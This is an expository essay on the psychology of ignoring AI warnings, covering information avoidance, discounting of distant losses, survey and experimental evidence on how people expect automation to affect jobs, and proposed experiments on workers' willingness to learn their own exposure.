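People's motives for not finding out are harder to establish when no payment is involved. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Only 23% of this group, about 4% of everyone tested, said they had been afraid of the result. Some of the others may have been afraid without admitting it, or may have been busy.

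People also avoid information outside the laboratory. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that people logged in to their retirement accounts more often on days when the stock market had risen. An investor who hears that the market has fallen can guess that her own savings have fallen too, and she puts off looking. Golman and colleagues call this the "ostrich effect". Logging in takes the same few seconds whether the market has risen or fallen, so the attention it requires cannot explain the difference.

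Investors might check their accounts less after a market fall because they have less reason to trade. Sicherman and colleagues (2016) checked this using two years of data on a very large number of investors. Markets close at weekends, so a second login on the same weekend reveals nothing new. Investors still made these logins more often when the market was up, and the pattern was even stronger than on weekdays. They seem to have been enjoying good news, which is not quite the same as avoiding bad news, but both are consistent with feelings influencing the decision to look.

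Investors who avoided looking at their investments when the market fell in 2007 tended to do the same in 2008, although the market was very different. Those with large holdings avoided looking more, even though they had more at stake. If workers are similar, the ones with most to lose from automation might be the least willing to check their risk. But a saver who does not look during a slump may be better off, because she will not sell in a panic, whereas a worker who ignores a real threat to her job loses time to retrain.

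People who avoid an answer may then plan as if it were good. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Those who had not taken the genetic test made the same kinds of life decisions as people who had tested negative, and very different ones from people who had tested positive. The clerk who closes the page and orders the new kitchen would also be planning as if the answer were good.

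### How often people would rather not know

Emily Ho, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein created a scale to measure how much people want to know things that may be unwelcome. They gave 380 people a series of scenarios about health, money and what others think of them, according to *We often choose to avoid learning information that could benefit us* (Reynolds, 2020). One scenario was about whether they would want to know how an investment they had passed up was doing. On average, participants said they would definitely or probably not want the information 32% of the time. For example, 29% would rather not know how stress had affected their long-term health, and 24% would rather not know that a friend hated a book they had given as a present.

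These answers are about imagined situations, and a participant might decline because the information seems useless, such as what became of the book. Still, people gave similar answers four weeks later. In another study, participants could choose, two weeks after the survey, to visit a website with information they might prefer to avoid, such as their own risk of burnout or a comparison of men's and women's pay in different occupations. People who had scored as avoiders were more likely to decline.

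Avoidance was not related to income, age, gender or education, but people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset, avoided more. So well-educated people may also prefer not to know, and explaining the facts more clearly may not help them. Even people more inclined to want troubling information often had at least one subject they preferred not to know about. AI was not one of the three subjects on the scale, so the 32% is not an estimate of how many people avoid information about AI.

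### Not knowing whom one harms

People may also stay ignorant so that they can be selfish without feeling guilty. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* by having participants choose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In one version of the experiment, participants could see that A gave another person $1 and B gave that person $5, and most chose B.

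In the other version, there was an even chance that the other person's payments were reversed, so A might be better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), reports that 44% chose without clicking. Among participants for whom A was the harmful option, 37% took B, compared with 74% when everyone could see the payments. Many people seem to be generous only when they cannot avoid knowing that the selfish option would harm someone.

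A click still takes a little effort and delays the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this difference by having participants open one of two folders. One revealed the other person's payments and the other kept them hidden, so looking and not looking took the same effort. Of those offered the choice, 53% opened the folder that kept the payments hidden. The experiment had only 54 participants, and half of them had no decision to make, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

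Since then, researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis that pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others. Having the option to avoid it made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less common. Grossman and Hua found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant in 14 studies, and they mention experiments, including some in Norway, that did not find the effect.

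*Expressive voting versus information avoidance* tests this idea in an experiment on climate change, in which people made choices that could harm others, either alone or by voting. In every setting, participants chose selfishly less often on average when they could see the harm from the start. The difference was most noticeable among people who decided alone and in one of the voting settings.

Unlike these participants, most people who ignore warnings about AI are not choosing whether to harm anyone. The experiments better fit a manager who is about to replace the payroll department with software and does not ask what will happen to the staff. They may also fit someone who uses a chatbot every day and suspects she would feel obliged to stop if she read about its risks.

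### How much of it is laziness or confusion

Vu and colleagues concluded that selfishness was the main motive, because participants who stayed ignorant were more likely to choose the selfish option. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) make a good objection to this inference. Participants who do not look have no reason to choose anything but the selfish option, A. As far as they know, B pays them a dollar less and is just as likely to hurt the other person as to help, so someone who skipped the button out of boredom would also take A.

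How the choice is presented also makes a large difference. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Grossman found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to find out, 25% when they had to click either way, and only 3% when they had to click to remain ignorant. Nearly all of the ignorance may have been inertia, or ignorance may be useful as an excuse only to people who haven't visibly asked for it. Grossman and Hua favor a strategic interpretation, because participants readily click when ignorance would not give them an excuse to be selfish.

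Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated these motives with a control condition in which the money that would have gone to the decision maker went to another participant. A person with no money at stake has no selfish choice to excuse, so if she still does not look at the information, she must have some other reason. The working paper covers 4,626 participants in four studies. In the third study, which included the most variations, they removed possible reasons one after another.

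| Whose money was at stake | How participants could stay ignorant | Stayed ignorant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own and another person's | By skipping the information | 65% |
| Two other people's, possibly in conflict | By skipping the information | 52% |
| Two other people's, never in conflict | By skipping the information | 45% |
| Two other people's, never in conflict | By choosing not to see it | 20% |

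Removing the participants' own money lowered ignorance by about 13 points, so selfish excuses accounted for roughly a fifth of it. Across the four studies, Exley and Kessler put the share at between 19% and 34% at most. Removing any conflict between the two other people lowered ignorance by another seven points. This drop was not statistically reliable on its own, but the second study found a reliable drop of 12 points. The largest drop came when participants had to say whether they wanted to look. Since they had nothing to excuse in this condition, the effect must have come from laziness, inattention or confusion. Participants did care about other people's payments. When they could see all the payments and one option was better for both people, 98% chose it. In the published version (2023), with 6,421 participants, Exley and Kessler also concluded that image concerns matter less than one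 might have expected.

This experiment compared different groups of people, whereas tho Pesch and colleagues followed the same 878 people through several decisions over ten days, with charities receiving some of the money. When their own money was at stake, 23% of participants stayed ignorant, compared with 20% when they divided money between two charities and 13% when one option was simply better than the other.

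The researchers then sorted the people who had stayed ignorant with their own money at stake. A third of them had also ignored the information in both of the other situations, which suggests that they were not paying attention. Another 19% had looked only when there was no hard choice, which suggests that they disliked hard choices. About 41% had ignored the information only when their own money was involved. Roughly half of these, or 21% of the whole group, fully matched the strategic explanation because they had been generous when they could see everything and selfish when they could avoid looking. Most of the rest of the 41% were selfish either way, and may have stayed ignorant to avoid feeling bad or because the answer made no difference to them. If all of them were avoiding guilt, the strategic share would be closer to 39%.

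The strategic motive is real but probably a minority one in this kind of experiment, even though experimenters designed the situation to tempt people. This is a reason to be cautious about using it to explain most public inattention to AI. But the experiments involve small sums and strangers, and they measure guilt rather than fear. A person who could lose her career might have much stronger feelings about finding out, and also a much stronger reason to overcome them.

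### How to test it on AI

None of these experiments offered people information about AI. The closest model for an experiment that would is *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance*, in which researchers offered participants a chance to calculate their risk of prediabetes and recorded who declined. The researchers told some participants that a physician would contact them to arrange a blood test if they scored high, and told others only that they would receive information about what to do next.

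An experiment on automation could work similarly. Researchers would ask workers about their jobs, estimate how exposed each job is to AI, and ask each worker whether to show the estimate on the next screen. Workers would have to click "yes" or "no", and the next screen would take equally long to read either way, which would remove most of the difference in effort between the two choices. Before offering this choice, the researchers would ask workers what estimate they expected and how much they trusted such estimates.

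Some workers would still say no out of boredom. To find out how many, the researchers would offer a randomly chosen group something equally long and useful but unlikely to frighten them, such as an estimate of the time they could save by learning a new spreadsheet function. If 20% refused this and 30% refused the AI estimate, boredom could account for two thirds of the refusals of the AI estimate. The researchers would need about 300 workers in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

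Distrust could still explain the remaining third, so the researchers would compare equally skeptical workers who expected high and low scores. If dread were the reason, those who expected high scores should refuse more often, and some should refuse even when offered a few dollars to look. Many of them should then agree to look if offered a free place on a retraining course. As in the clerk's case, the course would make the estimate both more useful and less frightening, so the researchers should offer it to some workers whether or not they looked. To test whether workers were avoiding a duty, the researchers could tell another group that a career adviser would call anyone with a high score. A worker who would look only if no call followed is avoiding the obligation more than the news.

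A test on AGI would be harder to interpret, because there is no personal score and people can do little with the answer. Researchers could offer a short summary of experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, but many people would decline it because they have no use for it. The researchers should therefore also offer a summary on a topic that is equally remote and useless but not frightening, such as experts' estimates of when people will first land on Mars. If people declined both summaries equally often, fear would not be needed to explain why they declined the one on AI.

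## Putting off a danger that seems distant or doubtful

Some people understand a warning about AI but put off responding to it. Suppose a payroll clerk reads that software will do most payroll work within ten years. She may believe this but care less about losing money in ten years than about losing it next month, which economists call discounting. She may believe it but picture it too vaguely to see what she could do about it. Or she may think the forecast is wrong. None of these explanations requires her to want to stay ignorant, although a distant date is a convenient excuse for someone who does.

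### What a later loss is worth now

Economists often describe discounting with one of two formulas. Under exponential discounting, a loss *L* due in *t* years weighs *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is a yearly discount rate. Each extra year of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, the loss weighs *L* / (1 + *kt*), where *k* measures impatience, and the weight falls steeply over the first few years and more slowly after that. The table uses *r* = 10% and *k* = 0.16, which make the two formulas nearly agree at ten years.

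| When the clerk would lose $10,000 | Weight today, exponential | Weight today, hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 2 years | $8,264 | $7,576 |
| In 10 years | $3,855 | $3,846 |
| In 30 years | $573 | $1,724 |

A person who discounts future losses exponentially at 10% a year would pay no more than $573 today to prevent a $10,000 loss in 30 years. At 3%, she would pay up to $4,120. In both cases she knows about the loss but gives it a low weight.

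Hyperbolic discounting can also make people break their own plans. Suppose the clerk will lose $10,000 in year 10 unless she takes an $8,000 course in year 8. Today the course weighs $3,509 and the loss $3,846, so she plans to take the course. In year 8, the course costs the full $8,000 but the loss, still two years away, weighs only $7,576, so she doesn't enroll, even though she may have sincerely worried about the loss for eight years. Someone who discounted exponentially at 10% a year would make the same plan and keep it, because the loss would weigh $8,264 in year 8.

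Discounting explains less about AGI. A 10% annual discount rate implies that a death 30 years from now matters about a seventeenth as much as a death today. Few people would accept that about their own children, though they may still behave as if they did.

### Distant events look vague

According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about an event more abstractly when it seems far away. This "psychological distance" can be in time, place, likelihood or the kind of people affected. The clerk may picture "machines doing office work" when she thinks about automation in 2060, but when she thinks about next spring, she may picture her manager asking her to check the new software's output, and wonder why he needs it checked.

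Construal level theory holds that people think about why something is worth doing when an event is distant, and about how they would do it when the event is near. The theory therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion, which campaigners sometimes draw, that people will act on a danger if it feels close. A clerk who expects her job to be automated soon could think about the two bus rides to an evening class as easily as about her salary.

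Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for climate change. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who felt climate change was closer were generally more concerned about it. But the concern may have come first and made climate change feel closer. Some respondents were more willing to act when they expected serious effects in developing countries, even though those countries are far from Britain.

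Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed opinion polls in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and argued that most people already think climate change is happening now and affecting places near them. They also found that experiments that made it seem closer did not consistently lead people to do more about it. If they are right, seeing climate change as distant can't be the main reason people fail to act on it.

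The first finding may not apply to AI. People can judge climate change partly by the summers they have lived through, but they have no experience of AGI to judge by, so those who see it as distant may be right. The second finding might apply, and two political scientists have tested something close to it.

### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival of this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own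 jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

If people believed the texts and discounted losses as in the table above, the 2026 version should have worried them far more. A loss two years away weighs about 26 times as much as one 36 years away under the exponential formula, and about five times as much under the hyperbolic one.

But the abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the groups given the three texts and compared them with the control group, they found more concern about technological unemployment but no change in policy preferences.

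UC Merced's own news article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports this result inconsistently. It says in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, and in another that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry. The abstract contradicts the first statement. The writer may have been thinking of the pooled result, which the article calls modest. That result means that reading any of the texts raised concern, whatever its date.

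An experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them would reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Menon and Zhang might therefore have missed an effect if an early date made only three or four people in a hundred more worried. They would probably have detected an effect close to the 26-fold difference in weight.

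Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than the 2026 one. This is plausible, since AI researchers in a large 2022 survey gave a median date of about 2060 for machines that outperform humans at every task. But the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the 2060 text produced more worry than the 2026 text about losing jobs *within the next decade*. Credibility alone doesn't explain this, since someone who believed the 2060 date should have felt fairly safe until the 2050s. Perhaps participants imagined a gradual process that would finish in 2060 and take the first jobs much sooner. The difference could also be due to chance, since three texts gave three opportunities for one to stand out. Even if one text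 has a statistically significant effect and another doesn't, the two effects may not differ reliably.

Motivated disbelief could produce the same pattern, since people might reject a threat two years away because it is more unwelcome than one 36 years away. If workers in jobs exposed to automation rejected the early date no more often than equally well-informed people in safe jobs, ordinary doubt would be enough to explain the pattern.

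### Would people react differently now?

AI has advanced a great deal since March 2024, and about half of Americans told Quinnipiac in 2026 that it was developing faster than they had expected. An early date might now seem more believable. It also has more respectable backers. *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in July that economists had joined technology leaders in urging governments, companies and the public to prepare.

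On the other hand, 2026 arrived without job losses anywhere near the scale described in the texts. That proved people who dismissed the date right about jobs, and it may make those who believed it harder to convince about 2030. Concern has also risen, so a text has less room to raise it further. The effect of an early date on worry could therefore have changed in either direction, and only a new experiment with new dates would show which.

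The result on policy is more likely to hold, because Zhang had found similar results before chatbots became popular. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Nor did it reduce opposition to globalization, although one might expect people to blame foreign trade less after hearing about robots. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that participants became no more likely to support retraining programs. People may see little point in demanding programs they don't expect the government to deliver.

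More information can also make people less worried. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. When they gave a random group scientific information about the likely effects, concern fell. The information moved people's policy demands in opposite directions, depending on their earlier beliefs about the future of work. The first version of the paper dates from July 2022, so a similar text today might be less reassuring.

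### What the public expects, and when

Many people who aren't worried about AI think the danger will never come, not that it is distant. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, asking whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. The table adds up the answers for five of these.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
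| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

Only 13% of respondents expected AI to greatly increase unemployment but thought this was more than ten years away. These are the people a campaign could reach by arguing that the danger is near, and more than four times as many thought it would never happen. Distance matters more for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nearly three quarters of those who expected it to escape human control thought this was more than ten years away, though the most common answer overall was that it would never happen.

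More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do every job as well as a human (28%). These two answers are hard to reconcile, since a superintelligent machine could presumably do ordinary office work. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs like hairdressing or nursing when they read "all types of jobs", or they may have answered the questions without comparing them. Fors Connolly and colleagues say it is unclear how informed the public's guesses are.

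Wishful thinking could explain only some of the answers. It fits people's expectation of medical breakthroughs soon and their doubts about most of the bad outcomes, but they were equally doubtful that living standards would improve, which they would presumably like. It also doesn't explain why about two thirds of those who expected higher unemployment expected it within ten years, compared with half of those who expected better living standards.

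The survey has weaknesses. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not", so someone who thought mass unemployment had a 30% chance probably counts as a "never". Swedes may also differ from Americans. The Pew Research Center asked about the next 20 years as a whole, so its results can't show whether the 71% of Americans who expect fewer jobs expect the losses by 2028 or by 2045. Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs* reports that 63% of those aged 65 and over expect fewer jobs, compared with 74% of those aged 30 to 49. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that the United States was the third most pessimistic country in Pew's international survey.

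A more recent survey asked Americans about a specific date. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, compared the public with four groups of specialists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

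In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent in every group, including the public, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, about the size that an aging population would cause anyway. So the typical member of the public, like the typical economist, expects AI to improve soon but doubts that it will put many people out of work by then.

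### Underestimating growth that speeds up

People might doubt forecasts about AI because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate growth that compounds, usually by treating it as if it added the same amount each time.

Suppose the longest job a program can finish on its own goes from one hour to two hours in six months. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every six months will predict 11 hours after five years. If it instead doubles every six months, it will reach 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A forecast that the program will soon handle a six-month project sounds absurd to the person who expects 11 hours.

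Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias by paying a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about how savings grow. They described each person's answers with a number, α. At a constant growth rate *i* over *T* periods, a person with bias α thinks that one unit will grow to

(1 + α*i*)^*T* + (1 − α)*iT*

This formula gives correct compound growth when α is 1 and a straight line when α is 0. About a third of the sample answered as if α were 0. In the example above, the growth rate is 100% every six months for ten periods, so a person with an α of 0.5 would predict about 63 hours, which is too low by a factor of 16 even though she knows that growth compounds.

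Correcting the bias can change what people support. In March 2020, as coronavirus cases multiplied in the United States, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to think cases were growing in a straight line. Helping participants understand the growth correctly increased their support for social distancing. If warnings about AI fail for the same reason, a worked example of exponential growth might do more good than predicting an early date.

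With the virus, though, people knew what was doubling and could see the count each day. With AI it is less clear what will keep doubling, or for how long, and more capable programs do not translate directly into lost jobs. Extending an exponential curve too far is also a mistake, and people who understand compound growth can still disagree about what to expect from AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, recounts a debate in which Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defended the expectation that rapid progress will continue and soon produce an AI remote worker much faster than a human. The scenario's forecasts for the next few years rely heavily on extending past trends, such as growth in computing power. His opponent, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, expects industries to take decades to reorganize around AI, as they did with electricity. Lifland conceded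 that this was plausible, though he thought it much less likely.

### Good reasons to doubt the forecasts

Forecasts of automation have a poor record. Wladawsky-Berger recalls that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a work week of about fifteen hours by 2030. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many report a shortage of them.

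Some AI forecasts look less accurate than they were. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could feasibly do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. In 2023, the first of those dates, American unemployment was below 4%. The forecast may still have been right, because it was about what machines could do, and employers can leave a feasible task with a person for years. But someone who remembers only "40% of tasks by 2023" has a fair reason to take the next forecast less seriously.

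Forecasts also become more dramatic as people repeat them. In *Why AI (Probably) Won't Take Your Job*, Lehman (2026) writes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, claims AI will take half of all white-collar jobs within four years. In May 2025 Amodei had said that it could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs in one to five years. Lehman contrasts the stronger version with a survey of 6,000 chief executives in four countries, who expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The executives know their own hiring plans, so their answers are good evidence about the next three years. Their answers are much weaker evidence about the next ten, because few of them can have planned for systems that don't exist yet.

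Experts disagree about when, or whether, AI will do serious harm to workers, so a layperson cannot get a date from them. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sorts them into the alarmed, who expect large and rapid harm to workers, the patient, who expect gradual change over several decades or longer, and the excited, who expect more new opportunities than losses. Technology executives also contradict one another. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse", that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called AI an excuse for layoffs, and that Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos predicted a labor shortage. A reader could also discount their claims because all three sell AI or the equipment to run it.

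Even the same experts give very different dates when the wording changes. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast.

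But their errors don't all run in the same direction. The forecast of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the result of a similar survey a year before, and the forecast for occupations was 48 years earlier. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about Kapoor's position, remarks that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 most people would have thought "decades" was quite fast. Unreliable forecasts are therefore a reason to be unsure of the date, and they don't justify confidence that it is far away or that nothing will happen.

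### When waiting is sensible and when it is costly

An uncertain person may do best to wait, because the evidence will be better next year. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 20% chance that software will take her job, which would cost her $50,000 if she were unprepared. An $8,000 course would protect her completely. Her expected loss without the course is $10,000, so taking it now is better than never taking it. But if she could find out in a year whether she would lose her job, she could wait and pay for the course only if needed, at an expected cost of $1,600 (20% of $8,000).

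Waiting is less attractive if the harm may arrive before she can finish the course. Let *x* be the chance that, if her job is going at all, she finds out too late. The expected cost of waiting is then

20% × [*x* × $50,000 + (1 − *x*) × $8,000]

This is less than $8,000 if *x* is below about 76%, so the clerk can be quite pessimistic about how much notice she will get and still be right to wait.

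Waiting is harder to justify when the harm is much larger than the cost of preventing it, as with a permanent loss of human control. Suppose a government could remove a 20% chance of an irreversible harm 125 times as bad as the cost of the precaution. By the same calculation, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of finding out too late is below about 3%. Extinction is permanent, whereas a country can recover from high unemployment, though many of the people affected may not. A delay that would be prudent for retraining could therefore be reckless for AGI.

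This argument depends on the 20% estimate. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would reject the same precaution, because the expected harm would be only an eighth of its cost. She might also doubt that any available precaution would work, or fear that it would create new dangers, such as giving a few governments control of the technology. People who agree that waiting for proof could be fatal can therefore still disagree about whether to act, again because their forecasts differ.

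Governments have cheaper ways to prepare for job losses than acting as if the worst forecast were true. Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* does not predict widespread displacement, but argues that governments should test how well their economies would cope with it, as regulators do with banks. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists in the 2026 survey gave, on average, a 14% probability to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days. In that case, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 61.9% to 59.3%. People who think such progress is unlikely agree with the economists, but a one-in-seven chance is high enough to justify some preparation.

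Waiting for evidence also makes sense only if a person looks at the evidence when it comes. If the clerk says she will retrain when other firms in her town start replacing payroll staff, a friend can ask her in a year whether any have. But if she has stopped asking former colleagues how their jobs are going because she doesn't want to hear the answer, she is avoiding the evidence she says she is waiting for.

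## Expecting automation to reach other people's jobs

People can accept a forecast about automation, including its date, and still do nothing because they expect it to affect somebody else. A payroll clerk may think that software will replace most office workers by 2035 but not her, because nobody else in the building understands the pension scheme. Personal exemption means expecting a widespread harm but also expecting to escape it. It is a form of strategic ignorance if the clerk believes she is safe partly because the thought of losing her job frightens her. But she could also have made an ordinary mistake, or she could be right that her knowledge of the pension scheme protects her job.

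Researchers look for personal exemption in two ways. They can ask people about jobs in general and about their own job, then compare the answers. Or they can ask how exposed people's own occupations are to automation and compare the answers with an outside estimate.

People are often much more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. Far more Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about losing theirs. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) cites a survey in which 54% of Germans thought that structural change, such as the spread of digital technology, produced more losers than winners, but only 27% saw themselves as losers. The two figures are compatible, so the gap need not reflect wishful thinking. If 27% of Germans lose, 20% gain and the rest end up about where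 they started, losers outnumber winners even though most people don't lose.

### If one job in five disappears

Everyone in a group can expect automation to cut jobs and still expect to keep their own, without anyone being biased. Suppose 100 people have 100 jobs, and they all know that 20 of the jobs will disappear but not which ones. If a pollster asks whether there will be fewer jobs, all 100 say yes. If she asks whether they will probably lose their own, all 100 say no, because each has an 80% chance of keeping it. Twenty of them will turn out to be wrong, but their answer was reasonable given what they knew.

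In practice, workers usually know something about their own risk. Suppose 20 out of 100 workers do routine work and each have a 90% chance of losing their jobs, while the other 80 each have a 2.5% chance. The average is still 20%, so those 80 can correctly say they are safer than average.

| Situation | Expect fewer jobs | Expect to lose their own | Average stated chance of losing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
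| Everyone has a 20% risk and knows it | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| 20 workers have a 90% risk, 80 have a 2.5% risk, and all know their own | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| The same risks, but all 100 think theirs is 2.5% | 100 | 0 | 2.5% |

In the last row, 20 workers are badly wrong about their future, yet the yes-or-no answers are the same as in the first row, where nobody is wrong, and only the percentages differ. If workers judge their own risks correctly on average, their stated chances of losing their jobs should average out to the share who will lose them.

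Researchers can look for bias without knowing the future. They could ask a representative sample of workers what share of all workers will lose their jobs to AI, and then ask each person how likely they are to lose their own job to AI. If the average answers were 20% and 8%, the two averages could not both be right. The questions have to be about people losing jobs, because a job can also disappear without anyone losing it, as when a payroll clerk retires and is not replaced.

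### Does using AI bring the danger closer?

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, makes a similar objection to reading the gap as bias. His bulletin, from the Phoenix Center, a law and economics think tank in Washington, D.C., uses a Pew survey from December 2022. Of the employed adults he analyzed, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford argues that nobody can call this difference optimism without knowing the workers' true risks, which nobody has observed. Even workers who judged their own risk perfectly could produce such a gap, because some jobs are more exposed than others.

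Ford therefore compared people who used AI often with people who used it less. If personal risk simply seems abstract to most workers, heavy users should find it easier to imagine AI affecting their own work. If workers are reasoning their way to a comforting conclusion, heavy users should feel safer, because they have seen AI make mistakes and can use them as evidence. If feeling safer than other people is a fixed habit, using AI should make no difference. Ford cites Weinstein (1980), who found that people put their own odds of misfortune below average for many kinds of event, even when they had accurate information about how common the event was.

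Ford estimated that, among workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy AI users and 49% of light users also expected a major impact on themselves. Among the other workers, about 9% of heavy and light users alike expected a major impact on themselves. He concludes that using AI makes the risk feel personal, and predicts that the gap will close as more people use it.

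The data are too weak to support this prediction. About 35% of the workers counted as heavy users when ChatGPT had been public for only about two weeks. Few of them could have learned from a chatbot what AI could do to their jobs, and many may have been thinking of voice assistants or film recommendations. Pew also asked about a "major impact", which Ford treats as concern, although some heavy users may have welcomed it. He acknowledges that heavy users may have had more exposed jobs, and his industry categories were too broad to rule this out.

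Strategic ignorance could also produce Ford's result. A worker who would rather not know what AI can do might avoid using it, and would then count as a light user who expects no major impact on herself. Ford's test is evidence against the idea that people use AI and then explain the danger away, but it would not detect people who avoid AI altogether.

Better data could show whether workers are too optimistic. Researchers could ask workers how likely they are to lose their job to automation within ten years, then check employment records. If a quarter of those who said 10% lost their jobs to automation, the group was too optimistic. A quicker method would be to ask payroll clerks and accounts assistants about both occupations. If each group thought the other's job was more at risk, they could not both be right. But this would not show that either group was avoiding an unpleasant thought. People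 know which parts of their own job are awkward to automate, such as a payroll clerk's work on the pension scheme, and may not realize that other people's jobs have such parts too.

### How much of their work Germans thought machines could do

In May and June 2022, Lergetporer and colleagues asked 3,012 employed people in Germany what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation could be automated. They compared the answers with scores from the Job-Futuromat, a website run by the research institute of the German employment agency. Experts had judged whether existing technology could fully automate each task. Social workers, for example, scored 0% and administrative employees 100%.

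About 68% of workers guessed too low, 21% guessed too high and 11% came within five percentage points. Errors were largest in the most automatable occupations. In occupations where machines could do at least half of the tasks, the median guess was 30% and the median score was 75%. In the others, the medians were 20% and 25%, respectively.

Workers in both groups made similar guesses, so those in highly automatable occupations were bound to be further from the correct answer. Their larger error does not mean that they were deceiving themselves more. Most workers may have had little idea of the answer and picked a fairly low number. Those in highly automatable occupations were also slightly less confident in their guesses, which would be surprising if they had convinced themselves that they were safe.

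The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group the score for their occupation. In highly automatable occupations, workers who saw it thought machines could do about 43% of the tasks in their own job, compared with 30% among those who did not. They were slightly more worried about their future at work, by 0.16 standard deviations. They put their chance of taking a long training course within two years at about 42% instead of 38%, and their chance of retraining for another occupation at about 31% instead of 26%. They were also willing to give up a little more of their pay while training.

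In less automatable occupations, the score had no reliable effect on training plans. When the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the effects in highly automatable occupations remained statistically reliable, but the difference between the two groups did not.

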